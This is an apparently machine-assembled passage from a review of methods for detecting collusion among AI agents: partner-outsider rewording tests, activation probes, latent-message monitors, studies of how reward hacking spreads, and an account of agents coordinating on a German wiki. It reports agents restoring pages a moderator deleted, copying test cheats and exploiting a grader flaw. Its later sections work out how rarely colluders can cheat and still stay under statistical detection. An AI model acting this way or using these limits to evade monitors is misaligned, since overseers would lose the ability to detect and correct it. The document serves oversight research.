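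Measuring regret also requires knowing what each agent would have earned from other choices. Researchers know this in a simulation they built, but nobody knows the best possible argument in a real debate. An overseer who has planted an error, however, knows one thing that an honest opponent should point out.

### Reactions to a reworded message

If two agents share a code, the one receiving a message should react to its exact wording, while an agent that doesn't know the code should react only to its meaning. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) bases a test on this difference.

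The experiment uses a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers that runs for ten hours. Each seller can send one message an hour, which the other sellers read before they set their next price. In the coded markets, seller A tells seller B to hold its price by starting a message with S, and to lower it by starting with L. A's messages are short remarks about the market from a fixed script. Each remark has an S version and an L version with the same meaning, and A follows a random schedule in choosing which to send.

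To run the test, the overseer takes the stored prompt that B received in some hour and replays it several times with A's original message, then replays it with a paraphrase that keeps the message's meaning but changes its wording. The overseer then repeats both steps with an outsider, a fresh copy of B's model in B's position. The outsider sees the public history but not B's private instructions or notes.

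Let *p*(*a*) be the share of replies in which an agent takes action *a* after the original message, and *q*(*a*) the share after the paraphrase. The actions are to lower, hold, raise or withdraw the price. The size of the reaction is the total variation distance:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

The test result is the average reaction of the partner minus the average reaction of the outsider:

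gap = mean TV(partner) − mean TV(outsider)

Suppose B holds its price in 90% of replies to the original message and lowers it in 10%, but after the paraphrase holds it in 30% and lowers it in 70%. Its reaction is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider's reaction is 0.05, the gap is 0.55. Replies vary even when the message stays the same, so Denamganaï subtracts the difference between two sets of replies to the original. This correction can make a result slightly negative.

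Denamganaï ran ten markets in each of five conditions and replayed 40 hours per condition. In one condition, A had the code and also announced a price plan in plain words. The plan agreed with the code in some hours and contradicted it in others, so the last two rows of the table come from the same ten markets. The last two columns count the markets that an AI monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged as collusive based only on the messages.

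| Market | Gap (95% interval) | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, A announces its plan | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
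| Code, announced plan agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, announced plan contradicts | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The gap between the partner's and the outsider's reactions was large whenever the pair had a code and close to zero otherwise. In a first version of the coded condition, the partner's average reaction was 0.615 and the outsider's was 0.000.

A gap near zero would mean little if the outsider ignored A, so in the markets where A announced its plan, Denamganaï measured how much the outsider's choices depended on what A said. The effect was small (0.05, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.10), but a second way of sorting the replies gave a clearer effect of 0.14.

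In the markets where A had only the code, the monitor could not have found evidence of collusion by reading A's messages, because their S and L versions meant the same thing and came from the same script as in the markets with a shared bonus and no code. Its alarms in the markets without collusion are harder to judge. The unscripted sellers there talked openly about price floors, which a competition authority would probably want to investigate, so the monitor may have detected real coordination that was counted as innocent in the experiment. It never named A and B as the colluding pair.

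This test needs no access to the model's internal states and doesn't require the overseer to break the code. But it works only for codes that depend on the exact wording. If the pair agreed that any remark about the weather means "hold", a good paraphrase would still mention the weather and B would react as before. The test also can't detect collusion through the shared bonus, because the messages then carry no instructions. And since the outsider is a copy of B's model, it would understand any code that both copies had learned in training, which would shrink the gap.

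Denamganaï used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and gave the agents their code. The experiment shows that the test can detect a code that a partner follows, but it does not show that agents would invent one.

### Reading the agents' internal states

An overseer who runs the models can also examine their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it turns input into output. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* tests activation probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from these numbers.

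The researchers trained the probes on 50 committee decisions. In one, a hospital committee chooses which of two patients will get a liver. Four agents discuss the options in public and vote. In the collusive version, two of them know that a major hospital donor wants the liver to go to the patient with the weaker medical case, and they agree in private how to argue for that patient. After the researchers dropped runs in which the pair didn't carry out its plan, 36 collusive runs remained for training.

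The probe finds a direction **d** that separates the colluders' activations from those of honest agents. A new agent with activations **z** gets the score *s* = **z** · **d**. A higher score means that the agent's activations are more like the colluders'.

### Combining the scores of several agents

The overseer usually doesn't know which agents to suspect, and four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more. With one known group and a known effect on its scores, the best test would be the evidence ratio that Wald used. The generalised likelihood ratio extends this to unknown groups by trying every possibility and keeping the one that fits best:

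Λ = [max over *G* and *θ* of P(scores | *G* colludes with strength *θ*)] / P(scores | all honest)

If something about honest agents is also unknown, such as their average score, the denominator uses the value that fits best as well.

When the noise in the scores follows a bell curve, the formula reduces to simple rules. If collusion raises one agent's score, the overseer only needs to check whether the highest score is unusually high. If it raises two scores out of four by the same amount, the result is:

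ln Λ = *D*² / (2*σ*²)

Here *D* is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. If *D* is 3 and *σ* is 1, ln Λ is 4.5, so the scores are about 90 times as likely under the best-fitting collusive pair as under honest play. This ratio overstates the evidence, because the overseer chose the pair after seeing the scores. Four honest agents would produce an average *D* of about 1.3, so the threshold for flagging a pair has to allow for this.

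No single rule is known to be best for every kind of collusion. A rule that checks the highest score can catch one agent colluding blatantly but miss many colluding faintly, while a rule that checks the average can do the reverse. Suppose an overseer has 100 scores, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an honest average of 0. If one agent colludes and scores 5, the highest score reveals the collusion, since 100 honest agents would produce a score that high only about three times in 100,000. The average would rise by just 0.05, half its standard deviation. If all 100 agents collude and each score rises by 0.5, the average rises by five of its standard deviations, but the highest score would typically be about 3, which 100 honest agents would match or exceed about one time in eight.

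The researchers compared five rules, including the two above, on blackjack games in which two players used a hidden code and on six other settings, such as code review and stock recommendations. The probes had no training on any of these settings. The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst rule for each model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Blackjack, best rule | Blackjack, worst rule | Other settings, best rule | Other settings, worst rule |
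|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

In blackjack, the best rule for each model was nearly perfect, but an overseer would have to choose a rule before knowing which would work. For GPT-OSS, the rule based on how similar the agents' activations were achieved 0.99, while the rule based on the difference between the top two and bottom two scores achieved 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

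AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at the low false-positive rates that overseers need. In the six other settings, the best rule for Llama caught 38% of collusive runs while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 1% of all runs involved collusion, only about 28% of its flags would be correct. The 1% false-positive rate is a rough estimate, because those settings had only 36 honest runs. Detection was even harder in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, the best rule's AUROC in these settings fell to 0.64, though it stayed at 1.00 in blackjack.

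### Hidden signals at the blackjack table

In blackjack, a player who tracks the cards can tell when the odds favour a large bet. In each of 20 collusive games, one player tracked the cards and signalled the odds to a partner through casual table talk. Each pair invented its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the odds were bad, a casual question about the game meant they were neutral, and an enthusiastic remark about the table's luck meant they were good. The partner-outsider test would probably miss this code, because a paraphrase would preserve it.

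Language models could detect collusion by reading the table talk, but their accuracy depended on the model and on what it was told. A Qwen judge flagged 1 of the 20 collusive games, and 3 after the researchers told it about card counting. Without guidance on what to look for, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 20 collusive games and all 20 honest ones. Given a description of the scheme, it caught 19 collusive games with 9 false alarms. Given examples of similar games as well, it caught all 20 with no false alarms. When the examples came instead from the committee decisions, which the probes had also been trained on, it caught 11.

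The bets also contained evidence of collusion. The correlation between the partner's bets and the state of the cards averaged 0.42, while for the other players it was close to zero. One game of eight hands is too short to accuse anyone, because unrelated numbers would often show a correlation of 0.4 by chance. Over all 20 games, though, the average is about four standard errors above zero. The overseer could therefore have detected the partners as a group by testing whether bets correlated with the cards.

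### When nobody told the agents to collude

The probes may have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive instead of collusion itself, because each colluder had a secret instruction earlier in its input and the honest agents did not. The researchers did make the final request to vote identical for all four agents, and they checked that a probe trained to separate two random groups of honest agents failed.

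They therefore tried the probes on an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which nobody told the agents to collude. Two agents review each other's work for ten rounds, but a software fault cuts their messages short, so neither receives enough to check the work properly. An agent that approves the work anyway counts as colluding. At least one agent did so in 229 of 480 rounds. Of the five rules, the best had an AUROC of 0.73, another had 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing.

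Claude Sonnet 5 judged that an agent's written justification or reflection revealed coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds. The agents might have colluded without writing about it, but it is equally possible that most of them never colluded and just approved work they hadn't been able to check. The researchers say they can't yet tell which. This also makes the probes' weak results ambiguous, because a detector can't find collusion in rounds that contained only poor judgement.

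A second attempt shows how hard it is to collect better examples. Groups of four agents could share a forbidden solution on a message board but were not instructed to. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted one.

### Messages that never become text

Agents can also communicate without words through latent communication, in which one agent passes part of its internal state directly into another agent's input. This saves time and leaves no transcript. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for such messages and tested it in auctions where a group of bidders tried to keep prices low.

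The monitor learns what ordinary messages look like without training on collusive ones. It first checks whether a message is unusual, then whether it changes the receiver's bids. Finally, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to look for features that ordinary messages rarely contain.

For the second check, the researchers compare the receiver's bids with those in a matching run, preferably one in which they blocked the message. If *p* describes the chances of each bid with the message and *q* describes them without it, the score is:

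*S* = max(0, mean bid under *q* − mean bid under *p*) + 5 × KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first part is how far the message lowers the average bid. If the average falls from 20 credits to 12, this part is 8. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures any other change in the pattern of bids.

The combined monitor averaged an AUROC of 0.993 when both agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. Mixed pairs are harder partly because the researchers had to translate between two models' internal formats. In larger auctions, with 25 to 100 bidders, the second check alone had an AUROC of 1.00, while the other two ranged from 0.50 to 0.67. Detection there relied mostly on changing the message and observing how the receiver responded, as in Denamganaï's test. An overseer who can't rerun the decision without the message couldn't use this method.

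The averages of 0.993 and 0.854 include collusion through open text as well as through latent messages, so they don't measure how well the monitor detects latent collusion alone. The tests in the larger auctions counted only latent collusion, and the combined monitor's AUROC there was at least 0.917, but all the bidders used the same small Qwen model. The researchers also worked out the secret code in advance and told the receiver to expect a private signal. A high AUROC doesn't imply serious harm. With Vicuna, an older open model, the monitor's AUROC was 0.994, although latent collusion reduced the auction's revenue by only 0.6 credits, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three models.

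### Cheating by imitation

Agents can break the same rule without any arrangement between them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

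Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each member submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

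A screen for pairs of agents that break rules together would wrongly flag many of these neighbours as colluding. Bajari and Ye's test for collusion in bidding gives the same false positive when several firms find the same rock under a road and all raise their bids. Shared instructions can also lead agents to cheat in the same way, even if they have never seen each other's work. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents who were not told this and worked in teams with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

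Vaid's results look more like copying than agreement. When the cheater also posted a message recommending the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. Agents didn't need a partner to copy from, since in 72 of 84 cases they copied a cheat that Vaid presented as their own earlier attempt.

An overseer could distinguish imitation from collusion by changing whose work an agent sees. An imitator should copy a stranger's accepted cheat about as readily as its partner's, so the partner-specific excess should be near zero. Erasing memory might also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

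The distinction affects the remedy, because separating two partners doesn't prevent imitation if both can still read the shared record. Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Monitors that read one another's past verdicts might spread leniency in the same way, although Vaid tested only programmers.

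Models differ greatly in how they respond to an accepted cheat in the shared record. One such cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A test for collusion therefore needs an honest baseline from the same model, shown the same shared record. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

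### From auctions and committees to debaters and monitors

None of these five studies involved debaters. The code-review setting in NARCBench, the benchmark that includes the committee decisions and blackjack games, comes closest to a colluding monitor. One agent submits code with a hidden security hole, and an accomplice writes a careful review that mentions only trivial points such as naming and comments. Two honest reviewers then comment. The best rule's AUROC was 1.00 for Qwen and Llama, 0.93 for DeepSeek and 0.80 for GPT-OSS, but each model had at most six collusive and six honest runs.

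The honest reviewers almost always found the hole, so the collusion rarely succeeded. This fits Drexler's argument that a single defector can spoil a scheme. A company that relies on one monitor has no honest second reviewer to expose collusion.

Collusion in a debate would also look different from collusion in a committee, where both colluders push for the same option. Debaters argue for opposite sides, so a colluding debater would help its rival mainly by leaving something out. A probe trained on agents that argue hard for a hidden goal might not detect this omission. Overseers would need to train probes on debaters that hold back, and to check that these probes don't simply flag weak debaters.

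The partner-outsider test seems easier to adapt. The overseer could plant an error in debater B's argument and record whether A points it out. The overseer could then reword the argument, keeping the error, and check whether A's behaviour changes more than a stranger's. The comparison with a stranger would matter more here than in the market, because an honest debater also has good reason to react to wording, for example by attacking an ambiguous phrase.

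Any of these detectors would also need to be tested on far more honest runs before an overseer could trust it. If a detector raises no false alarms in 20 honest games, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 10 honest markets, the upper limit is 26%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the overseer would need about 300 honest runs with no false alarms.

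## Evidence from agents in real use

In May and June 2026, agents took over a German wiki and started sharing answers to timed questions. They had no instructions to work together, unlike the agents in most experiments on collusion. The wiki's public edit history shows what they wrote.

### The wiki message board

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described the case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September 2026 by the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. They found about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. Most of the posts were on DSEWiki, an old programming wiki that people had almost stopped editing. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

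The agents had to answer a series of questions about US statistics, with only seconds for each. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a blog post about the report by the company noze, explains that each agent worked on its own task. The agents' instructions didn't mention other agents, and each agent ran for less than an hour and kept no memory afterwards. The report's authors don't know whether OpenAI was training or testing the agents.

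Many posts helped other agents prepare for later questions. One agent listed the US states its questions had covered so far and asked any agent further along to add the next ones. Another warned that a session would probably end as soon as an agent submitted its fifth answer, so agents should post that answer on the wiki first.

According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents began posting on DSEWiki on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting their pages. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. One agent detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July.

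The researchers uncovered this without a statistical screen. They went looking for agents after OpenAI disclosed in July that other agents of its own had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers soon identified at least 12 more sites.

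OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. The company called it a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. It also said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, and it promised to publish a framework within weeks. The European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

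It is unclear when OpenAI found out. According to the report's summary, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, OpenAI found out a day before the agents' activity plummeted. But noze reports that on 26 June, four days after the activity stopped, the wiki received a visit from 33 internet addresses linked to OpenAI.

### Cooperation without rivalry

Nobody had set these agents up as rivals. A wiki agent could usually share an answer with little harm to itself, much like a student passing notes in an exam, whereas a debater that helps its opponent lowers its own chance of winning. The case shows that agents can find a way to coordinate without instructions, but not that they would do so when one agent's gain is another's loss.

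In at least one case, helping did set the helper back. According to *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, by Shariq Murtuza, the Nightingale researchers describe an agent that sacrificed some of its own performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind. The agents kept no memory, so looking for returned favors would not detect this kind of help. The researchers had no access to the agent's internal reasoning, so they inferred its motive from its posts.

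It's also unclear how so many agents ended up on the same wiki. In a post, noze attributes it to a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a choice that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to find it obvious. Copies of one model may find the same wiki obvious. Willison suggests instead that OpenAI was training the agents during this period and that the training taught later agents where to look. OpenAI could test this by giving the same task to a version of the model from before the wiki activity began.

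The agents in the Hugging Face incident also left a written record of their coordination. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how they used an unauthorised message board. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don’t like* quotes METR's finding that the agents' reasoning contained only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by people.

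### A test that always finds coordination

Murtuza ran a permutation test on the wiki's records to measure how much the agents coordinated. Murtuza first counted the pairs of edits made to the same page within a set time by two different agents. A program then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and counted again after each shuffle to create a baseline. If agents were responding to one another's edits, the real count should be higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

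The first version of the test wrongly appeared to give overwhelming evidence of coordination, because the program had discarded every pair from a single agent before the test began. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, and the p-value was about 0.0005. Murtuza became suspicious because the count of pairs from different agents exactly equalled the total number of pairs. This mistake is easy to make if the same code also draws a network of links between different agents.

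A small example shows why this makes the test meaningless. Suppose agents A, B and C make two edits each. A makes edits 1 and 2 on one page, and B adds edit 3. On another page, B makes edit 4, and C makes edits 5 and 6. All the edits are close enough in time to count, which gives six pairs:

| Pair of edits | Agents | Kept in the faulty test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A and A | No |
| 1 and 3 | A and B | Yes |
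| 2 and 3 | A and B | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | B and C | Yes |
| 4 and 6 | B and C | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | C and C | No |

A correct test uses all six pairs, four of which come from different agents. If we shuffle the names among the six edits, the count is four in 60% of shuffles and six in the other 40%, so the real count of four is not unusual.

The faulty test keeps only the four pairs of edits by different agents, so the real count is four out of four. Shuffling the names may put the same name on both edits in a pair, which lowers the count to three or two, but it can never raise the count above four, so the real count is always the highest possible, whatever the agents did.

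With only four pairs, 47% of shuffles also reach the maximum, so the p-value would not be significant. With more than two million pairs, a shuffle will almost always put the same name on both edits of at least one pair, which keeps it below the maximum. The p-value is then 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles allow. Agents that had never read one another's posts would have produced the same result. Wolfers's basketball test used the wrong baseline, but unlike this test, it could have returned a null result.

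Murtuza then corrected the test by choosing the pairs without looking at the agents' names. The main version covered 606 agents with at least five edits each and left out eight general pages, such as the front page, that nearly every visitor edited. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (about 89%) came from different agents. Shuffling the names gave an even higher share, so the real edits clustered by agent more than chance would produce, with a p-value of about 0.001.

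This result held when Murtuza varied the minimum number of edits per agent, although the share of pairs from different agents ranged from 94% with no minimum to 79% with a minimum of ten. Adding back the eight general pages produced 20 times as many pairs and raised the share to 95%. Such percentages mean little without a baseline from the same pages and agents.

### Why the corrected test missed the messages

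The same records contain plenty of openly readable coordination. Murtuza identified 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the total, that appeared to pass information between agents. These edits contained terms such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer", references to question rounds, or signatures. Murtuza did not read all of them, but all 132 in a sample contained at least one term that strongly suggested communication.

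The permutation test missed this partly because agents often made several edits in a row while building long pages of links. These bursts created many pairs of edits by the same agent, which outweighed any tendency to respond to others.

The test also could hardly have detected coordination. If all 606 agents had made the same number of edits, shuffling the names would put two different agents in about 99.85% of the 27,162 pairs. Only about 40 pairs would come from a single agent, so even perfect coordination could raise the number of pairs with two different agents by only about 40. In the real data, 3,110 pairs came from a single agent. Murtuza warns that the test has limited power with so many agents.

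The test would miss an agent that read an answer on the wiki and used it without posting anything, because that agent would not appear in any pair. The test also depended on names that the agents chose for themselves. If two agents used the same name, an exchange between them would look like one agent editing its own page.

Direct links between events were more informative. The wiki's records connected some restored pages to their earlier deletions, and Murtuza found that agents under 53 names had restored pages 62 times after the moderator deleted them. This shows that agents persisted against the moderator, but several agents could have restored pages without any agreement between them.

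Simple mistakes in the analysis can also lead an overseer to conclude that there is little or no coordination. Murtuza's first search, which used general words such as "message" and "reply" among its terms, found only 33 posts that passed on information. Another program at first matched none of 5,217 deletions to the pages concerned because the page names differed between two files. After Murtuza fixed this, it matched 3,969.

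Silent collusion would be harder to catch because investigators would have no telltale words to search for. If the wiki agents had hidden their messages in ordinary-looking edits, the corrected test would have suggested that they were mostly working alone. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that agents are acting independently.

A better test would start from what the agents stood to gain, as the sumo and chess studies did. The wiki agents needed correct answers quickly. If they were using one another's posts, they should have done better on a question after an agent posted the answer than before. Agents might also improve over time for other reasons, such as further training, so the comparison should include questions whose answers no agent posted. OpenAI could run this test if it kept the agents' answers and times. An overseer who couldn't read the messages could still use the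 test, as long as they knew when the agents exchanged them.

### Have AI reviewers covered for other AIs?

None of the sources cited here documents a deployed AI monitor or reviewer covering for another AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who check just the flagged sessions would miss such a case.

The wiki records have provided one indirect test. In *How good are slop-vestigators?*, researchers gave the logs to twelve AI models, asked them to work out what had happened, and checked their reports against 38 findings from the human investigation. Six of these findings concerned where the agents came from and how OpenAI responded. OpenAI's models covered less of this material than other companies' models did, as one would expect if they were protecting other OpenAI agents.

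But OpenAI's models might just be more cautious about naming a source. To check, the researchers replaced "OpenAI" and "GPT" in the logs with "Anthropic" and "Claude" and changed the agents' network addresses to match. On average, OpenAI's models were about as unlikely to identify an AI company in the altered logs as in the real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% on these findings with the real logs and 24% with the altered ones, but there was no statistically significant bias towards a particular company.

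In a reply to a reader, the researchers put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%. Another reader suggested a model might recognise the writing style of its own model family even after the names had changed. Paraphrasing the posts would help test this, but the researchers thought it would be costly and hard to do well.

In another experiment, some agents exposed their peers rather than covering for them. Clark describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematics problems. They could share findings but competed for credit, and each problem disappeared from the list once an agent solved it. After the group had correctly solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, agents had used the flaw to "solve" the other 34.

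Nine agents exploited the flaw readily, and five more joined in after hesitating. Another 24 refused and objected, for example by filing bug reports or warning others on the public board, while the remaining 62 never noticed. Objecting made sense for an honest agent because the cheats were taking credit it could have earned. This behavior gives some support to the idea that rivals will expose one another, even when they are copies of the same model. But the objections did not stop the cheating, because nobody monitored the feedback channel during the run and the agents could not remove fraudulent proofs.

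## How colluders can avoid detection, and what overseers can change

The wiki agents wrote their messages in plain view. Colluders who want to stay hidden can cheat less often, and if they cheat rarely enough, no test of their results will reliably catch them. The rate they must stay below depends on the number of contests. The calculations below are new unless a source is named.

### The square-root limit

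Suppose two evenly matched agents play *n* contests and rig a share *f* of them for the side that needs to win. That side's win rate rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + *f*/2, as in the sumo calculation. An overseer who keeps Wald's evidence ratio multiplies it by 1 + *f* after each win and by 1 − *f* after each loss. The logarithm of the ratio then grows by this much per contest, on average:

(1/2 + *f*/2) ln(1 + *f*) + (1/2 − *f*/2) ln(1 − *f*) ≈ *f*²/2

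If colluders rig a fraction *f* of *n* contests, the expected evidence is about *nf*²/2. One unit of evidence multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. If the colluders keep the total at one unit, they can rig √(2*n*) contests. That is about 141 in 10,000 or 1,414 in a million, so a hundredfold increase in contests allows only a tenfold increase in rigged ones.

The square root appears because the typical variation in wins due to luck grows with the square root of the number of contests. In 10,000 honest contests, a side's wins typically differ from 5,000 by about 50. Rigging 141 of them adds about 71 wins, since that side would have won half of those anyway. In a million contests, the typical variation is 500 wins and rigging 1,414 adds 707, so the rigging stands out as much as before.

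One unit is still risky for the colluders. The last column of this table gives the power of the best test of the win count, at a false-positive rate of 5%:

| Total evidence | Rigged contests in 10,000 | Rigged contests in a million | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 units | 10 | 100 | 6% |
| 1 unit | 141 | 1,414 | 41% |
| 4 units | 283 | 2,828 | 88% |

The same law applies to steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking data such as photographs. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves it for a series of *n* independent yes-or-no outcomes, which could just as well be wins and losses. If the number of altered outcomes grows faster than √*n*, a detector's accuracy can approach 100% as the series gets longer. If it grows more slowly, every detector ends up doing little better than guessing. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (Ker, Pevný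 and colleagues, 2008) tested three ways of hiding data in digital images against four detection methods, and the results followed the law closely.

A bound from the cryptographer Christian Cachin covers every possible test, including those nobody has invented. Let *ε* be the relative entropy between innocent data and data with a hidden message, a measure of how much they differ. For rigged contests, it is about *nf*²/2. A test with false-positive rate *α* and a chance *β* of missing the message must satisfy:

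*α* ln(*α*/(1 − *β*)) + (1 − *α*) ln((1 − *α*)/*β*) ≤ *ε*

At a false-positive rate of 5%, this bound limits the power to about 71% for one unit of evidence and 7.5% for 0.005 units. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a simpler bound, in which power exceeds the false-positive rate by at most √(*ε*/2), where *ε* is the amount of evidence. Under it, colluders must keep *ε* at or below 0.005 to be sure that power stays within 5 percentage points of the false-positive rate.

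These limits apply only to the data that the overseer tests. Two agents that throw equally many contests to each other leave no evidence in their overall win rates, however many they rig. Similarly, Ker points out that a message that matches innocent data exactly is undetectable at any length. But the sender would have to know exactly what innocent data looks like, and Ker doubts that anyone could be sure of that in practice.

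### Where colluders have less room

Colluders are much easier to detect if the overseer knows which contests they would want to rig. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 contests have high stakes, and all 141 rigged contests are among them. If the overseer tests only those 500, 28% of the tested contests are rigged, and the expected evidence rises from one unit to about 20. To bring it back down to one unit, the colluders could rig only about 32 contests. Duggan and Levitt gained statistical power by concentrating on bouts in which one wrestler needed the win. Wrestlers could have hidden better by spreading their rigging over all bouts, but most of those wins would have been worth little to the buyer.

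A related result from Ker is that the secret telling the recipient where in the data to look must grow at least in proportion to the message, or a detector can try every possible secret. By analogy, "lose when the other man has seven wins" is a secret short enough for an economist to guess.

Colluders who need to cheat regularly also become easier to detect over time. If they limit the evidence they leave to one unit, they can rig 1.4% of 10,000 contests but only 0.14% of a million, and a second million lets them rig just 586 more. A debater that can help its partner only by sparing it routinely will eventually stand out. But counting results offers little protection against a colluding monitor, which may need to overlook only one serious violation.

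All of this assumes the overseer knows the honest baseline exactly. If the overseer knows it only to within 1 percentage point, colluders can rig 2% of contests indefinitely.

### How bidding rings respond to screens

Studies of known cartels put the chance that authorities catch and convict one at only about 10–20% a year, according to *Detecting Collusion from Nordic Procurement Auctions* (2023). At 15% a year, 44% of cartels would still be uncaught after five years. The 10–20% estimates come from cartels that were eventually exposed, and those that never were may be harder to find.

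The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that authorities often keep their screening programmes quiet for fear that colluding firms will find ways to evade them. Even authorities that acknowledge using screens rarely explain the method or say how often it succeeds.

The Japanese intervention mentioned earlier was a field experiment, and its results suggest that the fear is justified. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, told some firms that they might be engaging in illegal bid rigging. Afterwards, the researchers' test was less able to detect collusion in those firms' bids, though it still worked on unwarned firms. If the warned firms had begun to compete, one would expect their bid levels to change, but the levels did not change significantly, so the firms were probably still colluding.

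The evidence that firms in Tsuchiura kept their bids apart to avoid screens is weaker. In about 400 auctions there, Ortner and colleagues also found few winning bids near the reserve price, where a ring that wasn't worried about screens would bid. But they call all of this evidence only suggestive and note that a mediator who helped the firms coordinate could have produced the same gap between bids.

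Firms have also changed how they communicate. Chassang and Ortner describe companies that signal their plans to competitors during calls with investors, where strategy is a legitimate subject. Container shipping lines similarly announced future price increases publicly. Idowu and colleagues recount that the European Commission made them stop publishing price intentions they weren't bound to follow, but did not fine them.

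### What hiding costs a ring

Ortner and colleagues prove that if a regulator uses safe tests, which honest firms almost never fail, any ring of colluding firms that survives must have learned to pass them. A lack of alarms therefore doesn't show that the firms are honest. They also note that such tests can be useful even when no firm fails them.

Passing a regulator's test for collusion can reduce the colluders' profit. In a simplified model, two firms bid for contracts with a reserve price of $100,000. Without a regulator, both bid $100,000 and chance decides who wins. Suppose the regulator flags any firm that loses by less than $700 in more than a quarter of auctions. To pass, the colluders must keep their bids at least $700 apart in about half of the auctions. The loser can't bid above $100,000, so the winner must bid $99,300 in those auctions, and the average price falls by $350.

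This loss is small, and the regulator can't make it much larger without risking false alarms. By the model's formulas, when a bid costs $3,000 to prepare, no version of the test guaranteed to be safe could lower the average price by more than $375. The loss matters most to firms that were only just patient enough to collude. With less future profit to protect, each would rather undercut the other now, so the ring collapses.

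A ring that always keeps its bids apart will also fail the missing-bids test. The regulator can run both tests, since any combination of safe tests is safe. To pass both, the ring has to produce some close bids and some distant ones, as honest firms do, which leaves it less freedom to choose the most profitable arrangement.

### Collusion that tests miss

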